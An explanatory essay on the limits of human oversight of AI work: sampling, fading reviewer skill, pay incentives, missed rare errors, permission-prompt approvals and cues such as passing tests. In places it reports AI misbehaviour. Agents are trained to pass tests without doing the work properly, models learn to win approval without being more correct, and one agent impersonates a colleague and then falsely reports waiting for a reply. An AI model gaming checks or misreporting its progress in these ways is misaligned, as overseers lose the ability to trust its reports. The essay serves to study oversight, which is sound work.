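Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare catastrophes. Suppose one kind of error would cost $10 million, and a $10 check catches it 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the check isn't worthwhile, an overseer would need about 3 million checks that find no error, at a cost of $30 million. A system that made this error once in every 1,000 outputs would have a 70% chance of passing 600 checks, even though each check would prevent an average of $6,000 in losses. The overseer would do better to limit the possible damage, for instance by denying an agent access to the main bank account.

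The formula also holds only if errors occur independently. An AI system working from an outdated tax table might get every output wrong until someone replaces the table. If the overseer makes 50 checks a week for 12 weeks, her 600 checks cover only 12 separate weeks. Even if 50 checks were certain to expose a bad week, 12 clean weeks would still be consistent with up to 22% of weeks being bad.

A reviewer can't catch errors she doesn't know how to recognize. If she doesn't know that a contract clause is void under Spanish law, she will miss the problem in the 600th contract just as she did in the first. Her chance of detecting that error, d, is zero, so no number of clean checks can rule out that it is common. An AI monitor trained similarly to the system that wrote the contract may miss it too.

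Samples also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* warns that organisations in regulated fields validate a system once and assume it will stay reliable, although any update may change it. The article cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Some of the recalled devices may have been faulty from the start.

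An overseer who approves 1,000 outputs a month and gets a new model every month would have to make 600 checks each month to keep the same assurance. The old results are still some guide if the new model is similar. A fresh sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of revealing a jump in the error rate to 5%, but it could easily miss a smaller rise.

### How checking skill fades

Reviewers who stop checking may also become slower and less accurate, which raises c and lowers d when they need to check again. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include loss of skill in a model of how much AI work people can verify. They define a person's capacity for this as

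capacity = S × T

Here T is the time spent steering and checking AI systems, and S is the person's accumulated experience. An hour of an expert's time is therefore worth more than an hour of a beginner's. The cost of verifying a task is

cost = w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage and t is the time before the truth about an output emerges. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how an output will turn out, although experts' wages may rise faster than their efficiency.

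Experience itself grows with use and fades without it. With the symbols slightly changed, the equation is

change in S = a × study^γ × (work + σ × practice)^(1−γ) − r × S

Work is time spent doing measurable tasks by hand, and AI systems are increasingly taking over such tasks. Practice is time spent on exercises or simulations, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic they are. γ is how much the skill depends on theory, a is the rate of learning, and r is the rate at which experience fades. Study alone adds nothing because it is multiplied by work and practice. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a shortage of future reviewers if firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to learn, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop.

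Suppose experience fades at 10% a year and a reviewer stops practising. After five years she has about 61% of it left. At the same wage, a $10 check now costs her about $16.50, which raises the threshold from 0.83% to 1.4%. If her detection rate has also fallen from 60% to 50%, the threshold is 1.65%. At an error rate of 1.5%, her loss of practice alone has made checking no longer worthwhile.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that reviewers gain experience only from study, practice and doing the work themselves, not from verifying. This may be too pessimistic. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden errors after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, so people can probably learn something from reviewing with feedback.

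### Measured losses of skill

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of doctors whose clinics adopted AI. Before adoption, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

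AI may not have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after AI arrived differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures did not fall significantly. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the drop.

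A larger trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of these seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

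The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the Polish one. Such a drop would mean an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is below the Norwegian trial's 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12, though the two studies counted slightly different things. Neither study shows what happens to people who stop looking, because all the doctors kept examining patients themselves.

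Experiments with simpler tasks have found quick effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%.

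Liu and colleagues' screening may have exaggerated these differences, because it removed more weak participants from the group without AI. In a second experiment they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, with no clear difference in skipping. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain this result. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that how well people solved logic puzzles without AI depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

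After ten or fifteen minutes with an assistant, the participants may have lost motivation, especially as their pay did not depend on their answers. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in that time. But a reviewer who gives up sooner for lack of motivation will still miss more errors.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested a skill closer to an overseer's. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system and then judged new items alone. The AI system's help raised accuracy by an average of 21%, but by week four, accuracy on the new items had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because people missed more fakes. Their accuracy before each discussion did not change significantly, which makes a lasting loss of skill less likely than a habit of relying on the system during the session.

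People may notice their own checking getting worse. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times as they used AI more, found that they became less confident in their ability to verify its answers, even for straightforward problems. But confidence is only loosely related to skill. Margondai and colleagues note that earlier technologies give some reason to doubt that relying on a tool makes people less able. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics.

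Aviation may be the closest parallel to overseeing AI. Margondai and colleagues summarise research finding that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. These are the skills an overseer needs most. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that people who work with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots do without autopilot. Reading a random sample of outputs also gives some practice, but little in recognising errors if they are rare. If 0.5% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of them finds about one error in every 333 outputs checked.

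## Why more reliable AI systems get less attention from their reviewers

When an AI system rarely makes mistakes, a reviewer paid for correct results can earn nearly as much by accepting everything as by checking it. Suppose he receives $1 for each correct output. If 10% of outputs are wrong, accepting them all earns him an average of 90 cents each, and catching every error would add 10 cents. If 0.1% are wrong, catching every error would add only a tenth of a cent, though checking each output takes just as long.

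### What it costs to keep a reviewer checking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then give up on human review even when a person and an AI system together would perform best. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to many more ways of paying reviewers.

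In their model, the reviewer sees the AI system's output and chooses an effort e. At zero effort he submits the output as it is, and at an effort of 1 he finds every error. The employer can't observe his effort. If q(e) is the chance that he catches an error that is there, the share of submitted outputs that are correct is

accuracy = 1 − p + p × q(e)

With a reward of R for each correct output, slightly more effort raises his average pay by R × p × q′(e) per unit of effort, where the prime again stands for a rate of increase. He therefore works up to the point where this equals the rate at which effort becomes more costly. In a simple case, he catches errors with probability e, and effort costs him e²/2. His best effort is then

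e = R × p

so the employer has to set R at e / p. Suppose these amounts are in dollars, so that half effort on one output costs the reviewer 12.5 cents. Keeping him at half effort then requires the following rewards.

| Error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay at no effort | Average pay at half effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.50 | $4.75 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.50 | $49.75 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.50 | $499.75 |

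In every row, the reviewer earns 25 cents more with half effort than with no effort. As errors become rarer, the employer can keep that difference only by raising the reward for every correct output, including those the AI system got right by itself. If the reward stayed at $5, the level of effort that is best for the reviewer would fall from 50% to 5% at an error rate of 1%, and to 0.5% at a rate of 0.1%.

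Yin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer cares only about his average pay. The employer must pay at least C / p on average to sustain a given level of effort, where C depends on the effort and not on p. Random spot checks, such as paying only for correct answers on a random tenth of the outputs, don't solve the problem, because the AI system will have got nearly all of those right too.

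The payment needed to get a reviewer to check is much larger than the cost of his effort. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer working at half effort prevents one error in every 200 outputs. An employer who could observe the effort and pay 12.5 cents per output for it would gain if each error cost more than $25. An employer who can pay only for correct outputs gains only if each error costs more than about $10,000. If an error costs $2,000, checking is well worth the reviewer's effort, but the employer won't pay enough to get him to do it.

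This gap arises partly because payments in the model cannot be negative. In principle, a fee of 38 cents per output and a fine of $50 per error would produce the same effort at an error rate of 1%. But a reviewer would then lose the fees from more than 130 outputs for a single mistake.

### Bonuses for whole batches

Employers can also use more complicated rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Extra effort improves accuracy only when the AI system is wrong, so each improvement in accuracy has to be worth more as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the payment w at accuracy x has to satisfy

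w′(x) ≥ C / (1 − x)

These increases add up to a payment of at least C × log(1 / (1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. This minimum grows more slowly than 1 / p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1 / p) triples, while 1 / p rises a hundredfold.

The proof covers a single payment rule that has to keep the reviewer working at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can spend much less by paying a bonus for a large batch of outputs. In the example with a 1% error rate, a bonus of about $82 for 100 error-free outputs would also make half effort the reviewer's best choice. He would earn it about 61% of the time, so the average cost would be roughly 50 cents per output instead of $49.75.

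To pay this bonus fairly, however, the employer has to find out whether all 100 outputs are right, which may mean checking them all again. Even a reviewer who does what the employer wanted loses the bonus in about two batches out of five. The batch also has to grow as the system improves, because if the error rate fell to 0.1% and the batch stayed at 100, the cost would rise to about $5 per output. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors, called sentinel tasks, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI system is wrong.

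### When a less reliable system gives better results

Bastani and Cachon describe three ways a rational firm might respond to the paradox. It could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The last option can make sense even if the firm cares only about accuracy. Suppose the reward stays at $5 per correct output. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer catches half the errors, so 5% of submitted outputs are wrong. With a system that is wrong 15% of the time, he catches three-quarters of the errors, so only 3.75% are wrong. But a system with an error rate below 5% would beat both, even though the reviewer would check it less. At an error rate of 1%, he would catch almost no errors, but fewer than 1% of submitted outputs would be wrong.

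Catalini and colleagues describe a related result by Susan Athey and others, in which an organisation may benefit from leaving decisions with people, or even from investing less in making its AI reliable, if this keeps people gathering useful information.

Firms can also benefit from AI systems whose weaknesses are easy to predict. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors and the employer wants the reviewer to catch five. If the errors could be anywhere, rewards for correct outputs would cost $49,750. If all ten were in a recognisable group of 100 outputs, the error rate in that group would be 10%, and the employer could pay for checking only that group, which would cost $475.

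In these models, reviewers work only for money. Real reviewers have other motives too, as the maze experiments suggested, and these could lead them to do some checking when errors are rare. But even people who want to find errors are more likely to miss rare ones.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. People also tend to detect less the longer they keep watch, a separate problem called vigilance decline.

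The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe illustrated the low-prevalence effect with X-rays of 20 bags containing guns or knives, as WBUR (2011) reported. A typical participant in his experiments misses about four of them in a pile of 40 bags, but eight or nine in a pile of 1,000. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a larger effect in a laboratory baggage task, where the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. Training doesn't remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

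The effect may be particularly strong for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs studied these in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

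A similar fall in the detection rate would make inspection much less worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.15%, a $10 check that catches 92% of errors is worth its cost if each error caught saves at least about $7,200. If the check catches only 27% of errors, each one caught has to save at least about $24,700.

People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. Studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that there is no target. They also become more reluctant to report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that they usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections.

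This reluctance can be good judgement. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd in an output. If rejecting a correct output costs F, she should reject this one only if the odd feature is more common in wrong outputs than in correct ones by a factor of at least

((1 − p) / p) × (F / L)

With F at $50 and L at $2,000, this factor is only 0.025 when half of outputs are wrong, so she should reject an output unless she has strong evidence that it is correct. The factor rises to about 2.5 at an error rate of 1% and about 25 at 0.1%. A reviewer who follows this rule will miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer, even though she is making the best use of the evidence she has seen.

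Not all misses are like this. In the experiments in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people got used to answering quickly when targets were rare, and often knew just after saying there was no target that they had seen one. They caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often 60 participants' minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

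Haste alone probably can't explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing this effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was including bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms.

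Rewards help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had more influence on which ones people prioritised. A reviewer with a strong financial reason to look for rare errors may therefore still miss many of them.

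Most of this research is about finding objects in images, and reading a command or code may work differently. But a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it, just as an X-ray stays visible until the person examining it moves on. A user who approves a dangerous command therefore had as much time as she wanted to read it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts X-rays with the signals in older vigilance experiments, which soon disappeared.

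### What happens at Claude Code's permission prompts

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

An approval rate doesn't show how many of the few harmful commands users catch. If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a user who read every command and judged it correctly would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic thinks an approval rate of 97% suggests that many users are clicking without reading, but careful users would also approve nearly everything when harmful commands are this rare.

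Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, while another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

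Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers gives a more direct measure. The testers knew the research firm running the sessions was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Approving the dangerous command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers and Anthropic's AI monitor compared as follows on the same commands.

| Outcome | Number of commands | Share |
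|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the monitor blocked it | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the monitor blocked it | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither blocked it | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate didn't change.

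The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may also have concentrated on the coding task because they thought the firm was evaluating it.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Unless the research firm chose the timing at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. That could explain some of the fall even if nobody became less careful.

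Anthropic was testing its own product, but the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with its general conclusion that asking people to approve an action every few steps won't keep them safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions using the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, so those who chose the monitor may have been doing different tasks. An AI model also judged how serious the harm was. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions.

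People catch many more dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands.

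The players also blocked many harmless commands, including a routine command for clearing old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Research on rare targets would predict more detections and more false alarms when threats are common. But the players knew they were looking for threats and had chosen to play, so the frequency of threats may explain only part of the difference.

Frequent threats also didn't make everyone read closely. Players approved one threat 64.7% of the time because it was named like an ordinary project script, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

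### Good judgement or a failure of attention

A user who approves prompts without reading them may be making good use of limited time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, which fits this explanation, since a plan affects all the work that follows and often needs changes, while a single command is usually harmless.

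Research on older forms of automation gives some support to the same view. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of people who monitor automated systems too little. In one study, people paid less attention to more reliable systems when they also had other tasks, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. They seem to have moved their attention to work that needed it more, which Merritt and colleagues note may be rational. If reliability simply made people inattentive, it should have done so in both cases.

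But people don't always save their attention for important decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. For decisions that called for judgement, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. Some of this agreement may have been sensible, because such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. Still, an analyst who usually accepts the agent's preference contributes less judgement than the analyst's role is meant to provide.

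The broad permission rules are also hard to interpret. Users choose them in advance, so they are not momentary lapses. But a user who allows all Python programs may not realise that such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere, in which case the rule does not reflect a decision to accept the risk.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study could be due to testers expecting less danger, or to tiredness or boredom. Suppose a tester starts by expecting one prompt in 20 to be dangerous, as confidently as if she had seen 20 prompts and found one dangerous. After 50 harmless prompts, she should expect only one in 70, so she has less reason to read the next one carefully. A tired or bored tester would also read less carefully, even if she still thought one prompt in 20 was dangerous.

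Researchers could separate these explanations by giving testers a break. Rest should restore their attention without changing what they know about how common dangerous commands are. If they blocked 5% of these commands before the break and 17% after it, fatigue would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also announce that dangerous commands had become more common. Testers who had chosen to read less carefully should then read more carefully, while exhausted testers would probably improve less.

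It would also help to change the stakes, for example by charging testers $20 for each dangerous command they approved. If they then caught many more, their earlier approvals would look more like a choice. If they spent longer reading but still missed most of the dangerous commands, the problem would be their ability to notice danger. Eye tracking could show whether they had looked at the dangerous part of the command.

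Merritt and colleagues also report a proposal to judge complacency by comparing how often people monitor a system with how often they ideally should, rather than by whether they miss an error. By that standard, someone who never reads prompts may be acting sensibly or carelessly, whether or not one of those prompts eventually causes damage.

A user's regret about an accident is informative only if she is also asked whether she regrets her habit of approving prompts without reading them. Leaving 10,000 prompts unread saves almost 28 hours if each takes ten seconds to read. If one of them destroys a day's work, she will wish she had read it, but she may still prefer to leave the next 10,000 unread. But if she had meant to read every command that deletes files and approved this one without noticing what it did, her attention failed.

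## When a cue can stand in for inspection

An overseer who doesn't read an output usually still knows something about it, such as that the tests passed, the plan looked sensible, or a second AI system approved the result. Each of these is a cue, an easily checked sign that people use in place of inspection. A good cue lets people decide almost as well as they would after inspection. Political scientists have studied cues for decades because voters who don't study the candidates still have to choose one.

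### Voters who knew one useful fact

In 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. Badly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. On Proposition 103, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, while badly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position differed from the well-informed group by almost 50 points.

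A voter who wanted cheaper insurance could guess that insurers would oppose any measure that cut their income, and vote the opposite way from the insurers. The campaign groups' names were a less reliable guide because the industry had funded some groups that looked like consumer organisations.

The match was probably not quite so close, because the survey's knowledge score gave people credit for some questions they had left blank. With a stricter score, the general pattern holds, but the largest gap between the two groups grows from about 2 percentage points to between 8 and 10, depending on who counts as well informed.

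### When a source deserves belief

Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out a model of trust he developed with Mathew McCubbins. A voter must choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better. She doesn't know whether he is well informed or whether he wants the same result as she does, and he is free to lie.

An overseer with nothing else to go on should follow a speaker's advice only if he may know something useful and is more likely than not to share her interests. A well-informed speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his are opposed to hers. If she thinks shared and opposed interests are equally likely, his statement is as likely to be false as true. If she thinks he probably has opposed interests, she can't gain by doing the opposite of what he advises, because he will expect that and change his advice.

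Outside forces can give a voter reason to trust a speaker even when she doubts that he shares her interests. One is the chance that somebody will check what he says. Suppose a well-informed speaker has only a 30% chance of sharing the voter's interests, so what he tells her is true 30% of the time. If a fact-checker has a 50% chance of correcting any false statement before it reaches her, what she hears is true 65% of the time. A penalty for lying also helps, because it deters any speaker who would gain less than the penalty by misleading her. If she can see that he has paid to speak, she also knows that the outcome matters to him, though not which outcome he wants. In California, voters could infer the outcome insurers wanted from the insurers' business.

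The two researchers tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Before each prediction, an adviser told them "heads" or "tails". The adviser might not know the result and might gain if they predicted wrongly. In some rounds the adviser faced a penalty for lying, a chance of being checked or a charge for speaking. Lupia reports that in a range of such conditions, people could choose competently without detailed knowledge.

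People who rely on cues can also trust the wrong person. In a telephone experiment with 1,464 people, interviewers told most respondents that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. Lupia concludes that the host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how much they thought they agreed with him, and either impression could be wrong.

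### How far cues fall short

In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels complains that early work on cues paid little attention to how they mislead people. In 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing its husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought this gave Mexican-American voters good reason to be suspicious of Ford, but nobody knew whether the mistake was a reliable sign of how he would treat them.

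In a 1996 study of six presidential elections, Bartels estimated how people would have voted if fully informed, using the votes of well-informed people with similar characteristics. Actual votes fell about halfway between the fully informed votes and coin flips. On average, a person's chance of voting for a given candidate was about ten percentage points away from the fully informed figure. Bartels also found that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. These estimates assume that badly informed people would vote like well-informed people of the same background if they learned more, which may not always be true.

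Individual voters' mistakes would matter less if they cancelled out. More than 200 years ago, Condorcet proved that a majority of jurors is likely to be right even if each juror does only slightly better than a coin flip, provided that they judge independently. But millions of voters may misunderstand the same fact or see the same advertisement, and then their mistakes favor the same side.

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk used a less demanding standard for the same elections. Bartels reports that they took voters' opinions as given and found that about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched those opinions. In a 2001 study of simulated campaigns, Lau and Redlawsk found that relying on shortcuts helped people who knew a lot about politics but increased the chance that people who knew little would choose badly. If this applies to AI, cues may be least helpful in subjects overseers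 don't understand, which is where they most want them.

### What a passed test is worth

Developers who supervise coding agents use cues in much the same way. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, and several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One reviewed test results because that was easier than reading the code. Another thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a "complete black box". Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

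Trusting tests is like trusting a speaker, who should know the subject and share the listener's interests. Tests should cover what the overseer cares about, and the people or systems that wrote them should have wanted to expose errors. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Rerunning the tests is an easy way to verify that they passed, but it doesn't show that they were the right tests.

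Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change an overseer's estimate of the error rate. Suppose that 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and that 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones pass the tests. The probability that an output is wrong, given that it passed, is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55%

For an output that failed, the same calculation gives about a 49% chance of error. The threshold for the $10 check in the earlier examples was 0.83%, so the overseer should check the outputs that failed and leave the rest. In a batch of 1,000, she checks about 92 outputs for $925 and catches 27 of the 50 errors, which saves $54,000. Checking all 1,000 would catch only three more errors and cost about $9,000 more, leaving her about $3,000 worse off.

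### When training rewards the cue

Tests become a much worse guide if developers train the agent to pass them and it learns to do so without doing the work properly. Suppose that after such training, 90% of wrong outputs pass and the error rate stays at 5%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that pass | 91% | 95% |
| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | 0.55% | 4.7% |
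| Errors caught per 1,000 by checking only failures | 27 | 3 |
| Net saving per 1,000 from checking only failures | $53,100 | $5,500 |

The tests have become nearly useless, so the overseer should now go back to checking everything, which would save a net $50,000. But she sees only that the pass rate has risen from 91% to 95%. If she still believes that only 10% of wrong outputs pass, she will conclude that the error rate has fallen to about 0.3%.

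Real improvement would also raise the pass rate, so she has to inspect some outputs that passed. In a random sample of 100 of them, the $10 check would find about three errors after the training, compared with an average of one error per 300 outputs before it. Inspections the system can't anticipate are especially useful for keeping a cue reliable.

Human approval can go wrong in the same way. In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training language models on people's approval could make them better at convincing evaluators without making their answers more correct. Passing tests can also mislead. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents' fixes passed the tests but did not work.

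### Plans, explanations and track records

Many developers also judge an agent's work by the plan they agreed with it beforehand. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I just look at the plan," and did not care what the agent did in between. Reading the plan is useful because errors often start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors began in about the first fifth of the run, and in 56 cases the fault was a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if restored to an earlier state.

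A plan is only a statement of what the agent intends to do, and the agent may abandon it when it runs into difficulties. The developer can quickly check for departures from the plan by comparing it with the list of changed files. If an unexpected file has changed, the developer knows to inspect it, but the comparison will not reveal a wrong change to an expected file.

Progress reports can mislead for the same reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user who read only those reports would have thought Turner was slow to answer.

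Explanations are harder to trust than they used to be, because length no longer indicates effort. When an employee hands in a long, carefully referenced report, the employer can at least infer that somebody spent time on it. An AI system can produce an equally long report in a minute, whether or not the conclusion is sound.

Some kinds of explanation help more than others. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and gave some of them help from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, they benefited from good help and were not misled by bad help. Readers can check a passage from a source, as people could check the highlighted routes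 in the maze experiments, but they have to take a verdict on trust. The fact-checker could still mislead people by selecting the wrong passages.

Stated confidence is useful only if it varies with accuracy. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded confident. The researchers at Google DeepMind ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the usable answers agreed, rather than relying on the confidence it stated. This measure was fairly well calibrated, meaning that sentences with 80% agreement, for example, got the right verdict roughly 80% of the time.

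Bartels argues that voters often misjudge a government's track record, which seems the safest cue because it consists of results. Voters use this cue when they reward a government for good times and punish it for bad ones, but they give most weight to the economy in the election year and largely ignore earlier years. They also blame leaders for bad luck. After shark attacks killed four people in New Jersey in 1916, President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of the expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened.

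Overseers can make similar mistakes, like the programmers who stopped finding an agent's errors after seeing it succeed once. A good record is informative only if somebody checked the results and the new task resembles the old ones. A record of 500 routine refunds processed correctly is little evidence of how an agent will handle a disputed one.

Developers may have little choice but to use such cues, which Dhanorkar and colleagues describe as necessary adaptations because agents produce more than people can read. One of the developers shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and they "looked legit", so he was relying on cues even while inspecting the code.

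### Giving people the uncertain cases

An overseer can use a well-calibrated measure of confidence to decide which outputs people should review. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to do this for a fact-checking task in which people classified statements as true or false.

For each statement, an AI system gave a probability, x, that it was true. If the system is well calibrated and its more likely answer always stands, the decision is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen x gets the answer right. The statement should go to a person only if

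V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

If the AI system gives a statement a 97% chance of being true, and people who see that figure answer correctly 90% of the time, automating the decision is better. If the system's figure is 55% and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

V(x) already includes people's biases and any loss of effort caused by seeing the AI system's answer, so the designer doesn't need to model either separately. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in one experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements in another, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI system was confident and left the rest to people.

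Showing people the system's probability for those remaining cases added almost nothing, since an uncertain prediction contains little information. The probability was more useful when people had to decide every case, and a three-level signal worked nearly as well as the exact figure. People tended to give too little weight to the AI system's predictions because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this made their own information only slightly less precise.

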